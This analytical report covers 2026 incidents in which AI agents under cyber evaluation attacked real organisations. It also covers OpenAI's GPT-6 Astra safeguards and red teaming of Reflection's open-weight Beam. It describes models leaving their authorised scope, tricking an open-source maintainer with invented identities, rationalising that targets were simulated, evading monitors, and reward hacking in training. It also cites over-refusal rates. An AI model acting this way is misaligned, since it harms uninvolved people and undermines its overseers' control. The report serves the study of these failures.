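The research model may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from different points in the transcript.

Anthropic told Irregular about the first three cases on 27 July and tried to contact the organisations affected. It reached two that day, and neither had noticed the attack. Anthropic says it has since notified everyone affected in all four cases.

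Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. It later withdrew part of that explanation. When it edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Closing the internet connection would have protected the victims without correcting this behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the behaviour was.

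Other developers had similar problems with Irregular's tests. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI says that one of its models attacked a real website because the site's address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Irregular had intended that test to be isolated too. Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration gave Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta didn't name. The Record identifies the evaluator as Irregular. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), a report that the model also changed the company's internal systems remained unconfirmed. Meta had not published a full account, so outsiders could not tell who discovered the breach or when the company learnt of it.

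CyberScoop reported that Irregular admitted it had provided internet access "unintentionally". In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Irregular blamed human oversight, and said that the address was not widely known and that new ones can be registered after a test has been designed. The shared name explains why the model attacked this particular company, but it would have done no harm if the test had been offline.

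The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the weak point was the supply chain for evaluations, because a single vendor, Irregular, had built the tests in all four Anthropic cases. One mistake by a popular evaluator can affect several developers. But the developers could also have checked the connections themselves, and Irregular had no part in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

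### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

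Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds (about 21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

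In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. No one had built a monitor to watch the test itself. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of being alerted. The institute then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties and published its account on 4 August.

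OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack four days before the first of these actions. The institute admits that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had also mistakenly made some tasks look impossible, which may have encouraged the agents to look for other routes. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

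### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside testers had been unable to run these evaluations on its unreleased models for up to 39 days. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, for several weeks. OpenAI had shut down the research model and announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that both companies had stopped some work over safety concerns.

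There was reason to pause training as well as testing, because OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and did so more often as training went on. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that could be passed by cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations, but Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

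Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Keep the test offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed. Instructions should say that it must not use the internet, and should not merely claim that it has no access.
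- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

OpenAI's new rules require stronger isolation for risky code and two independent layers of network control. The company is also extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. When an alert reaches its safety, security and research teams, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under that rule, the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June would have had to justify not stopping it.

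The evidence that these measures work comes mostly from replaying the incidents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own cases, but a separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A replay can show that a measure catches a known failure, but the next model may fail in a way that the replay didn't test.

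Outsiders have checked little of this. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and their assignment did not cover the company's planned fixes. METR has since called for investigations that also examine whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes, and accepts that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate the company's four cases, with access to staff and to transcripts from other periods.

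### Realistic tests or contained ones

Containment does not always make a test less realistic. OpenAI and Irregular had intended to keep their agents off the open internet, so enforcing that restriction would not have changed the tests they had designed. The institute faced a harder choice, because an attacker can look up published exploits and download tools during an attack, and a model without those resources might seem less dangerous than it is.

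The institute has not ruled out internet access, but now requires testers to justify it and is building finer controls over what agents can reach. Anthropic will consider allowing internet access if the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of common standards and promises a paper on the subject. OpenAI says it wants independent laboratories to be able to keep testing rigorously and safely.

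Clearer instructions should make the tests only slightly less realistic, since human attackers also choose their targets. But clearer instructions may not be enough. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation, but Mythos 5 kept attacking despite all but the clearest evidence that its targets were real.

A fully contained test would also have missed the institute's discovery that an agent would deceive a real person without being told to. Evaluators can look for such behaviour with simulated people and companies, as the institute later did with GPT-6 Astra, but models may act differently when they think nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the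 environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

Some loss of realism still seems acceptable. Developers and evaluators choose to run these tests, but the open-source maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in one.

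## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber: expert findings and a restricted release

OpenAI was still dealing with the attack on Hugging Face when it found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was much better at breaking into software than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which a model can break into many well-defended systems without human help. It announced this the next day, paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios reported that the company had also delayed the release.

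OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model, on 1 September. Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public but blocked its most advanced cyber abilities for nearly all users. OpenAI hasn't said when it originally planned to release Astra, so the length of the delay is unknown. Customers began receiving the model less than four weeks after the August announcement.

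### The experts behind the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, into exploits. The score was hard to interpret because OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. In another internal test, on software resembling OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets and Sol one.

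These benchmarks don't settle whether a model is Critical, because the definition concerns well-protected real systems. Security experts therefore gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. Astra could search the web and share the work among up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends, as a researcher working with a model normally would.

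After 29 hours, Astra had combined several zero-days into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

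The experts were OpenAI's own employees. In August the company had not said whose assessments it was using, and readers could easily have assumed the experts were from outside. Their review mattered because an automated grader would probably have accepted the first browser exploit without noticing the missing protections. But OpenAI has not named the products, some of which may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't judge how well defended they were. The definition of Critical also requires success against "many" well-defended systems, and OpenAI describes two.

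### Irregular's results

Irregular supplied outside evidence on Astra's capabilities. Its misconfigured tests had led to several of the summer's breaches, but it told OpenAI that it had kept its Astra tests off the public internet.

In FrontierCyber, the main test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models must achieve set goals on real software and hardware, with no flaws planted for them to find. The paper reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for Sol.

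| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty levels are predictions and weren't very accurate. Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Astra solved none of the elite challenges, but there were only seven, so this doesn't show precisely where its limits are.

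Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used open-source database. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could have used it to run commands there. Astra also exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Astra was barely better than Sol at evading defences, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51%.

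Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts reported seeing two such attacks. The difference may come from how much time and computing power each group gave the model, or from what each meant by "hardened". Irregular's results are good evidence that Astra was far more capable than Sol, but they do not independently confirm that Astra could defeat the best-defended software.

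Later evidence from the UK AI Security Institute gave some support to the higher estimate. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, while Sol never succeeded. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no planted way in. A set-up error started the models further inside the network than the institute intended, though without any passwords. The institute stressed that a real attacker would still have to get in and stay ahead of any security team watching.

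### Simulated attacks on open-source projects

Before the release, the institute had tested what Astra might do without being asked. It based the test on the summer's incidents, in which agents had tried to slip malicious code into public software projects (a supply-chain attack). The institute gave Astra a difficult security challenge, a history of failed attempts and what looked like accidental internet access. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could not harm anyone.

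Astra sometimes wrote malicious code for a simulated project unrelated to its task. It invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

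The institute's own report on 28 September gave a higher rate. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The system card counted 60 attacks in 499 runs, whereas 29.2% of 499 would be about 146, so the two results must come from different runs or different ways of counting. The institute was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later figure may come from further runs under different conditions. Changing the instructions alone cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%, so neither 12% nor 29.2% is a reliable estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. The difference between them also doesn't mean that the model got worse in September.

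It is also unclear how far Astra believed that its environment was simulated. It often considered that possibility, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had worked out that nobody was real. But Mythos 5 reasoned that its environment was simulated while it was attacking a real company, so this belief gives real targets little protection. Astra also often asked the user for permission, and in some runs went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

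Astra had behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's own test. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and placed a decoy target nearby that the model had no permission to touch. Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, and Astra made none. In the institute's September figures, Astra behaved worse than Sol. This may be because a supply-chain attack takes many steps and Astra is better at finishing them. The decoy test alone would have given OpenAI an incomplete picture of Astra's behaviour.

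### New safeguards and how well they worked

OpenAI had to protect against users who wanted Astra to attack someone and against Astra starting an attack without being asked. It added or strengthened several safeguards and published some evidence for most of them.

| Safeguard | Published evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful cyber requests | Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial requests, Sol 59.0% | The requests were designed to defeat earlier models |
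| Stricter refusals for accounts that seem risky | No separate result for cybersecurity | The effect on wrongly suspected defenders is unknown |
| Classifiers that check conversations and block answers | The monitor that makes the final decision did about as well as GPT-5.5's | The test used deliberately difficult cases, so it doesn't give an everyday error rate |
| Training to stay within the task | Astra left the decoys alone | The UK institute saw it go out of scope in simulations |
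| Live monitoring for unauthorised actions | Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly all sabotage in one test | The system may stop an action only after some harm is done |

Chance doesn't explain the difference between the two models' refusal rates, since OpenAI gives margins of error of about 3 percentage points for Astra and 5 for Sol. But Sol's rate is low partly because attacker models wrote the requests specifically to get past earlier GPT models. Astra still helped with about one in twelve of the requests, although the released product's classifiers might have blocked those answers.

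Some of those classifiers detect patterns in the model's internal activity instead of its words. If the patterns suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether to block the answer. OpenAI first used this method with the GPT-5.6 models.

The live monitoring checks Astra's written reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end a session. This monitoring may become less useful as models improve, because Astra reveals less in its reasoning than Sol did and has more control over it. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In sabotage tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes kept the company's internal monitoring system from raising the most urgent kind of alert.

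Four private red-teaming companies attacked the safeguards before release. They had worked with OpenAI on earlier models and, unlike ordinary users, could see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI doesn't name the companies or report how long they spent. It also doesn't mention the UK institute in its account of the jailbreak testing. The institute had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and was never able to check the fix.

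OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to Astra's reasoning and the company's internal policies, were more successful. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks and was still testing those protections when it published the card.

Little evidence connects Astra's new safeguards with advice from outsiders. OpenAI attributes much of the tighter control over training and testing to the Hugging Face attack, and says that using Astra internally shaped the live monitoring. The private companies found nothing that qualified for a repair. The clearest contribution from outsiders is probably indirect. Outside testers had taken part in earlier rounds of testing, and OpenAI reran jailbreaks from those rounds. The system card mentions the Frontier Risk Council, which OpenAI had announced as a group of experienced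 defenders, but for its feedback on biological threats.

### A small group of testers and a great deal of friction

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user might be able to review a paused task and let it continue, but a task run through the API would stop.

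At first only a small group of alpha testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Access through Daybreak Blue, the tier of trusted access for defensive work, was to follow. OpenAI measured how much difference Blue made:

| Task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks for a red team | 7.4% | 76.9% |

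With Blue, Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analysing or patching flaws. Blue looks far more useful in these results than in OpenAI's earlier test of advanced requests. Astra completed only 3.5% of those requests even with Blue, but OpenAI had designed the test around work that Blue isn't meant to cover.

The figures also suggest how much these restrictions limited defenders. A defender outside the alpha group could get almost no help from Astra in proving that a flaw was exploitable. Those already approved for Blue could still use GPT-5.6 Sol, a less skilled model that completed 90% of such requests. Defenders without approval could not rely on either model for this work.

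OpenAI hasn't published the alpha testers' names or what they reported. On 5 November it began letting more organisations and individual researchers test Astra through Blue, according to Shao. The testers' experience may have given the company confidence to do this, but there is no public evidence that it did.

By then some researchers were complaining that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. One of OpenAI's tests gives the complaint some support. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra with Blue refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. But the complaint holds only for tasks that open-weight models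 can do. On the most difficult exploits, an attacker using a weaker model without guardrails may be no better off than a defender whose model refuses.

### Deciding which jailbreaks are serious

Four companies found no qualifying jailbreak, a result that depends on what counts as qualifying. OpenAI first assesses how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak unlocks. If it unlocks enough to matter, OpenAI then measures how much the jailbreak worsens the model's performance, since some jailbreaks make a model comply but leave it unable to do difficult work. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI first uses a small part of ExploitBench, then the whole benchmark.

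This method could have shown whether the answers the UK institute's jailbreak got from GPT-5.5 would have worked in an attack. But ExploitBench covers only one part of one browser, so a jailbreak that was very good at producing ransomware or phishing messages might not raise a model's score. OpenAI also hasn't published the scores at which a jailbreak counts as serious, so another company could report finding no serious jailbreaks in its own model while using a quite different standard.

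OpenAI announced on 1 September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. It didn't name the partners or say whether the system was the scale that Anthropic had begun drafting with Amazon and others after the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic's draft also covers how easily other people could obtain a jailbreak and turn it into an attack, which OpenAI's two measurements leave out.

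That omission could matter when a developer decides what to repair first. A jailbreak that takes an expert several days and works only for that expert is less urgent than a slightly weaker one that anybody can copy from a website. With a common scale, outside testers could also report a finding to several developers in the same terms, and a government could compare the developers' responses. But the companies drafting the scale would have their own products rated on it, so they have an interest in setting a high threshold for calling a jailbreak serious.

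### GPT-6 Cyber and the mock power plant

On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra trained to find flaws, prove they are exploitable and help fix them. OpenAI rated this version Critical as well, and gave it to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for advanced work such as simulated attacks. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber*.

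OpenAI also tried to make GPT-6 Cyber stay within the limits a researcher sets. In the decoy test, the model left the forbidden target alone in 99.93% of runs without the safety instructions that customers' versions receive, and in every run with them. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 94.49% of runs without the instructions. Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's preparations for cyber risks, conceded that GPT-6 Cyber might behave differently when it recognises a test. His caution is reasonable, given how differently Astra had behaved in OpenAI's decoy test and the UK institute's simulations.

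Before the launch, OpenAI worked with Dragos, a company that specialises in protecting industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports that they tested OpenAI's protections in a controlled laboratory, using the permissive models available through Daybreak Red. The requests became steadily more dangerous, from finding out what was on a network, to extracting sensitive data, to taking unauthorised actions on the equipment itself. A test like this can help determine when a safeguard should take effect, because an engineer taking an inventory of a plant would start with the same requests as an attacker.

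Rob T. Lee, Dragos's chief AI officer, said that a model given almost no instructions on a mock power plant distinguished the industrial equipment from the office computers, then found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage data from protective relays. A protective relay detects an electrical fault and tells a circuit breaker to cut the power. The flaws exposed the relays' settings and the rules for tripping the breakers. An attacker who knew these would have a better idea of how to cause a blackout or keep the protection from working when it was needed.

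ETV Bharat and ENTER.CO identify the model as GPT-6 Cyber, but Lee called it only "a frontier model". It may have been the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Daybreak Red also includes. If so, the result would understate what customers can now do.

Lee also warned that attackers need less and less skill for reconnaissance before an attack, ENTER.CO reports. A specialist in industrial systems is well placed to judge this kind of uplift, but the warning concerns preparation, and the published accounts do not describe a model taking control of the mock plant's equipment.

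OpenAI said it refined its safeguards after the testing, according to ETV Bharat. At launch, it blocked high-risk activity, particularly against power plants and water systems, and put more staff effort into detecting anyone using the models against industrial equipment. Dragos probably influenced these measures, which are better evidence of outside influence than anything OpenAI published about Astra's safeguards. But the accounts of the launch don't match any particular block to a particular finding. OpenAI was also already worried about industrial systems, because an attack on critical infrastructure was one of three disasters it had planned for when it designed Astra's safeguards in the summer. Dragos may therefore have helped OpenAI decide which activity to block more than it alerted the company to the danger.

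Dragos has a commercial interest in the partnership, which OpenAI announced with the model. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but press accounts of the launch include no figures for how often the safeguards stopped Dragos's requests, before or after OpenAI refined them. They also don't include figures for how often the new blocks stop a power company's own engineers. OpenAI could learn this from the additional infrastructure operators and national laboratories it plans to work with.

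## Reflection's Beam: putting testers' findings into training

OpenAI could add protections for power plants around GPT-6 Cyber because customers can reach the model only through OpenAI's systems. Reflection AI has no such control over Beam, its first open-weight model. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the company released Beam's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 16 October 2026. Beam's licence lets anyone use and modify it freely.

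Eleven days before the release, Reflection was still finishing its red teaming, and only a select group from a waiting list could use the model, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). The company planned to publish its safety results alongside the weights. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), which contains those results, is dated November, so users may have had the model for weeks before they could read how Reflection had tested it.

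Outside the model, Reflection describes only two protections. One is a short instruction in Mirror, the software that runs Beam and coordinates its tools, telling the model to ignore prompt injections in emails or web pages. In two tests using a single fixed attack, this instruction cut the attack's success rate from 3.1% to 0.3% and from 3.6% to zero. It protects Beam's users from attackers but doesn't stop those users from misusing Beam. The other protection is a usage policy, which forbids misuse but can't block it. The safety chapter mentions no classifier that screens cyber requests. Protection against cyber misuse therefore depends almost entirely on Beam's training. Testers' findings can improve the published version only if they arrive before its release.

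### Good at single tasks, stuck on whole attacks

Irregular evaluated Beam on private challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking networks and evading defences. Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60%, depending on the category. These rates are not comparable with the 38% that Irregular reported for Astra, which was tested on real products with no planted flaws. Beam completed none of the end-to-end scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which require a model to carry an attack through many stages.

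According to Reflection, Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks but could not plan and carry out a realistic operation. Irregular judged that the model, "in its tested form", did not materially change the threat.

Reflection also ran 50 of Irregular's challenges itself. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy ones, about half of the 21 medium ones and a few of the 14 hard ones, but failed the only expert one. The two best open-weight models in the comparison each solved 31 of the 50. Reflection calls Beam reliable at routine exploitation, which seems generous because most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges.

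Beam may be more capable than these scores suggest. Reflection had not tuned Mirror for security work and acknowledges that better supporting software could raise the scores materially. It also doesn't say whether either test used a version of Beam that rarely refuses, as OpenAI's framework prescribes for capability evaluations, so some of the failures may have been refusals.

### A rating that depends on other models

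Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk "Limited", citing Irregular's results. Under the company's Open Safety Framework, this means the model neither materially helps attackers more than defenders nor materially expands the threat, compared with similar open-weight models. The rating is about marginal risk, the danger Beam adds to what already exists.

The argument for this approach is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can download a better one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3, which Reflection compared with Beam, succeeded at multistage attacks in Irregular's tests. Irregular may have used different tasks for the two models, but an attacker who already has GLM-5.3 probably gains little from Beam.

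The baseline rises with each more capable release, so a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the best before it, could all be rated Limited even as open-weight models as a group become much more dangerous. OpenAI's High threshold, by contrast, stays the same whatever its competitors release. Reflection's rating is reasonable for Beam, which trails the leading open models at hacking. It would be harder to defend for a model that led them, and Reflection is already training a larger model than Beam.

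### 1,500 hours on 13 kinds of harm

Handshake spent 1,000 hours red teaming Beam, and Mercor spent 500. Both companies also supplied Reflection with human-written conversations for its safety tests. Their red teaming covered 13 kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, self-harm and copyright violations. Reflection doesn't say how they divided the time among these harms. An even split would have meant about 115 hours on cyber misuse, or roughly three weeks' work for one person.

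Reflection gives no information about these testers' security experience, though for biology it mentions two outside specialists in influenza research who helped design the scoring for a trial. Handshake and Mercor may have employed experienced penetration testers, but outsiders can't tell, so they don't know how well the testers could judge any exploits Beam wrote.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, added an automated attacker called Shade. The text-only cyber test had 100 scenarios, 54 malicious and 46 dual-use, and Shade could make up to 200 attempts at each. Few attempts succeeded, but Shade succeeded at least once in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry, where Beam was more resistant.

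Those two results are compatible because even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over 200 attempts. A company that hosts a model might notice the failed attempts and ban the account, but nobody monitors a user who runs Beam on their own computer.

Gray Swan also tested whether Beam would stay within the authorised scope of a security exercise. Beam stayed within scope in all five runs when it could solve the exercise that way, but left it in four of five when it could not succeed otherwise. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but agents in the summer's incidents had also left their authorised scope when their tasks were impossible or looked impossible. Reflection doesn't describe any change to Beam in response to the test.

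### How a failed conversation becomes training data

Reflection says it used red-teaming failures from earlier rounds to train Beam. It describes the steps in enough detail to show how a failure could become a training example, but it doesn't trace any particular failure through them.

Suppose a tester asks several harmless questions about server software, then gets the model to write an exploit for a named company's server. Reflection could turn the conversation into a lesson as follows:

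1. A model reads the conversation together with Reflection's safety policy and writes several possible replies to the last message, with its reasoning for each.
2. Another model, acting as a judge, discards any reply that still helps with the attack. If the request had been legitimate, it would discard refusals instead.
3. A further model rewrites the reasoning so that it reads as general thinking about safety and doesn't recite the policy.
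4. Reflection trains Beam's predecessor on the new reply without showing it the policy, so it has to learn to reach the same decision by itself.

The earlier messages stay in the example, even if they include harmful answers from the model. The model learns only from the last reply, which teaches it to stop helping after a conversation has gone wrong.

Reflection then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmless requests, and for refusing harmful ones or steering the user towards something safe. For jailbreaks, Reflection also gives the judge the attacker's real goal, so a disguised request is less likely to mislead it. Reflection used five harmful tasks for each harmless one, and dropped tasks the model already handled reliably.

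These lessons go into a separate safety model. Reflection produced Beam by training it to imitate both this model and another that specialised in coding and agent work, so Beam could lose some of what the safety model had learned. Reflection reports how the scores changed at each stage in relative terms. Working back from Beam's final results gives these approximate figures for all kinds of harm together:

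| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example replies | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Released model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Combining the two models then reversed much of both increases. Across these two later stages, refusals rose by about three percentage points for harmful requests and about one point for harmless ones. A developer who tested only the safety model would have overestimated how often Beam refuses harmful requests.

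Reflection also says it excluded operational hacking material, such as collections of exploits and malware source code, from Beam's training data. However, elsewhere in the safety chapter it describes filtering aimed at individual harms as something for future models, so it is unclear how thoroughly it removed this material.

### Whether the lesson generalises

A model that refuses an attack from its training data may only have learned to recognise that conversation, so the developer must also test it on conversations held back from training. These should include reworded attacks, similar but legitimate requests, and attacks by testers whose work wasn't used in training. Splitting the conversations at random isn't enough, because one tester's attempts may be so similar that the training data contains near-copies of the test attacks.

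The developer also needs a comparison model, trained in the same way but without the testers' findings. Otherwise, it can't tell whether an improvement came from the findings or from the rest of the training.

Reflection's safety chapter doesn't describe a held-back set of red-team conversations or a comparison of this kind, and it gives no results from before and after the red-team failures went into training. The figures for each training stage measure the combined effect of everything Reflection did in that stage, so they can't show how much the testers contributed.

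Handshake and Mercor tested the final version of Beam as well as earlier ones, so they could check whether their old attacks still worked. Reflection hasn't published what they found. Any failure they found in the final version was still present in the released weights.

Reflection's main safety test has 100 conversations for each of 15 kinds of harm. Handshake and Mercor helped write both these conversations and the training data, so Beam may have done well partly because it had learned their writers' phrasing. Gray Swan also supplied jailbreaks for both training and testing. Reflection used its main test throughout development to decide what to change, which could have tuned Beam to it. As far as is known, Irregular's evaluation doesn't have this problem, but it measured Beam's abilities rather than its refusals.

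On the main test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 87.8% for Meta's Muse Glimmer and 65.2% for GLM-5.3. Versions of Beam compressed to use less memory did about as well as the original. Beam is therefore among the more cautious open-weight models on cyber requests, released when Scale had found one open model helping with 44% of Scale's prompts. But these figures don't show that the red teaming made Beam cautious.

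The results are less encouraging for defenders. Across all kinds of harm, Beam answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of ambiguous, permissible ones. Many dual-use security requests would belong in the ambiguous group, and if Beam treats them like the others, it fails to answer nearly three in ten. Reflection doesn't give a separate figure for cybersecurity or mention asking working defenders what the model wrongly refused.

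On a sample of 100,000 ordinary prompts, Beam refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%, rates similar to those of other open models. Few of those prompts are likely to have involved security work, so the result is weak evidence of how often Beam wrongly refuses defenders' requests.

### What Reflection can still change

The company that hosts a model can respond to a new finding after release, for instance by changing a classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that reads a written policy each time it classifies a conversation. If a security professional reports that the classifier blocks routine malware analysis, the developer can edit the policy instead of retraining the classifier.

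The host can also change who has access. The Next Web observed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs what a model can do, not "who gets the keys", which is what OpenAI changed when it expanded Daybreak in August. A hosted model can have safeguards that don't come with downloaded weights. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time of the attack on Hugging Face would have prevented it.

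Reflection can publish a corrected version of Beam but can't recall the copies people already have. Businesses may well install the new version, while someone who benefits from the old version's faults can keep using it. Users can also alter a published model, so testing only the released version can miss some of the danger, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) points out.

An organisation that offers Beam to its staff or customers can still add its own classifiers and account checks. OpenAI's classifier is also open-weight, so the organisation could run it alongside Beam on its own computers. These safeguards would limit misuse of the organisation's service, but an attacker could download Beam and run it without them.

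Reflection argues that publishing weights improves safety because researchers everywhere can inspect a model and find its vulnerabilities. Many more people can now examine Beam than Handshake and Mercor could have employed, and Reflection invites them to report misuse and security problems. Their findings could improve the next model, but not the copies of Beam already in use.

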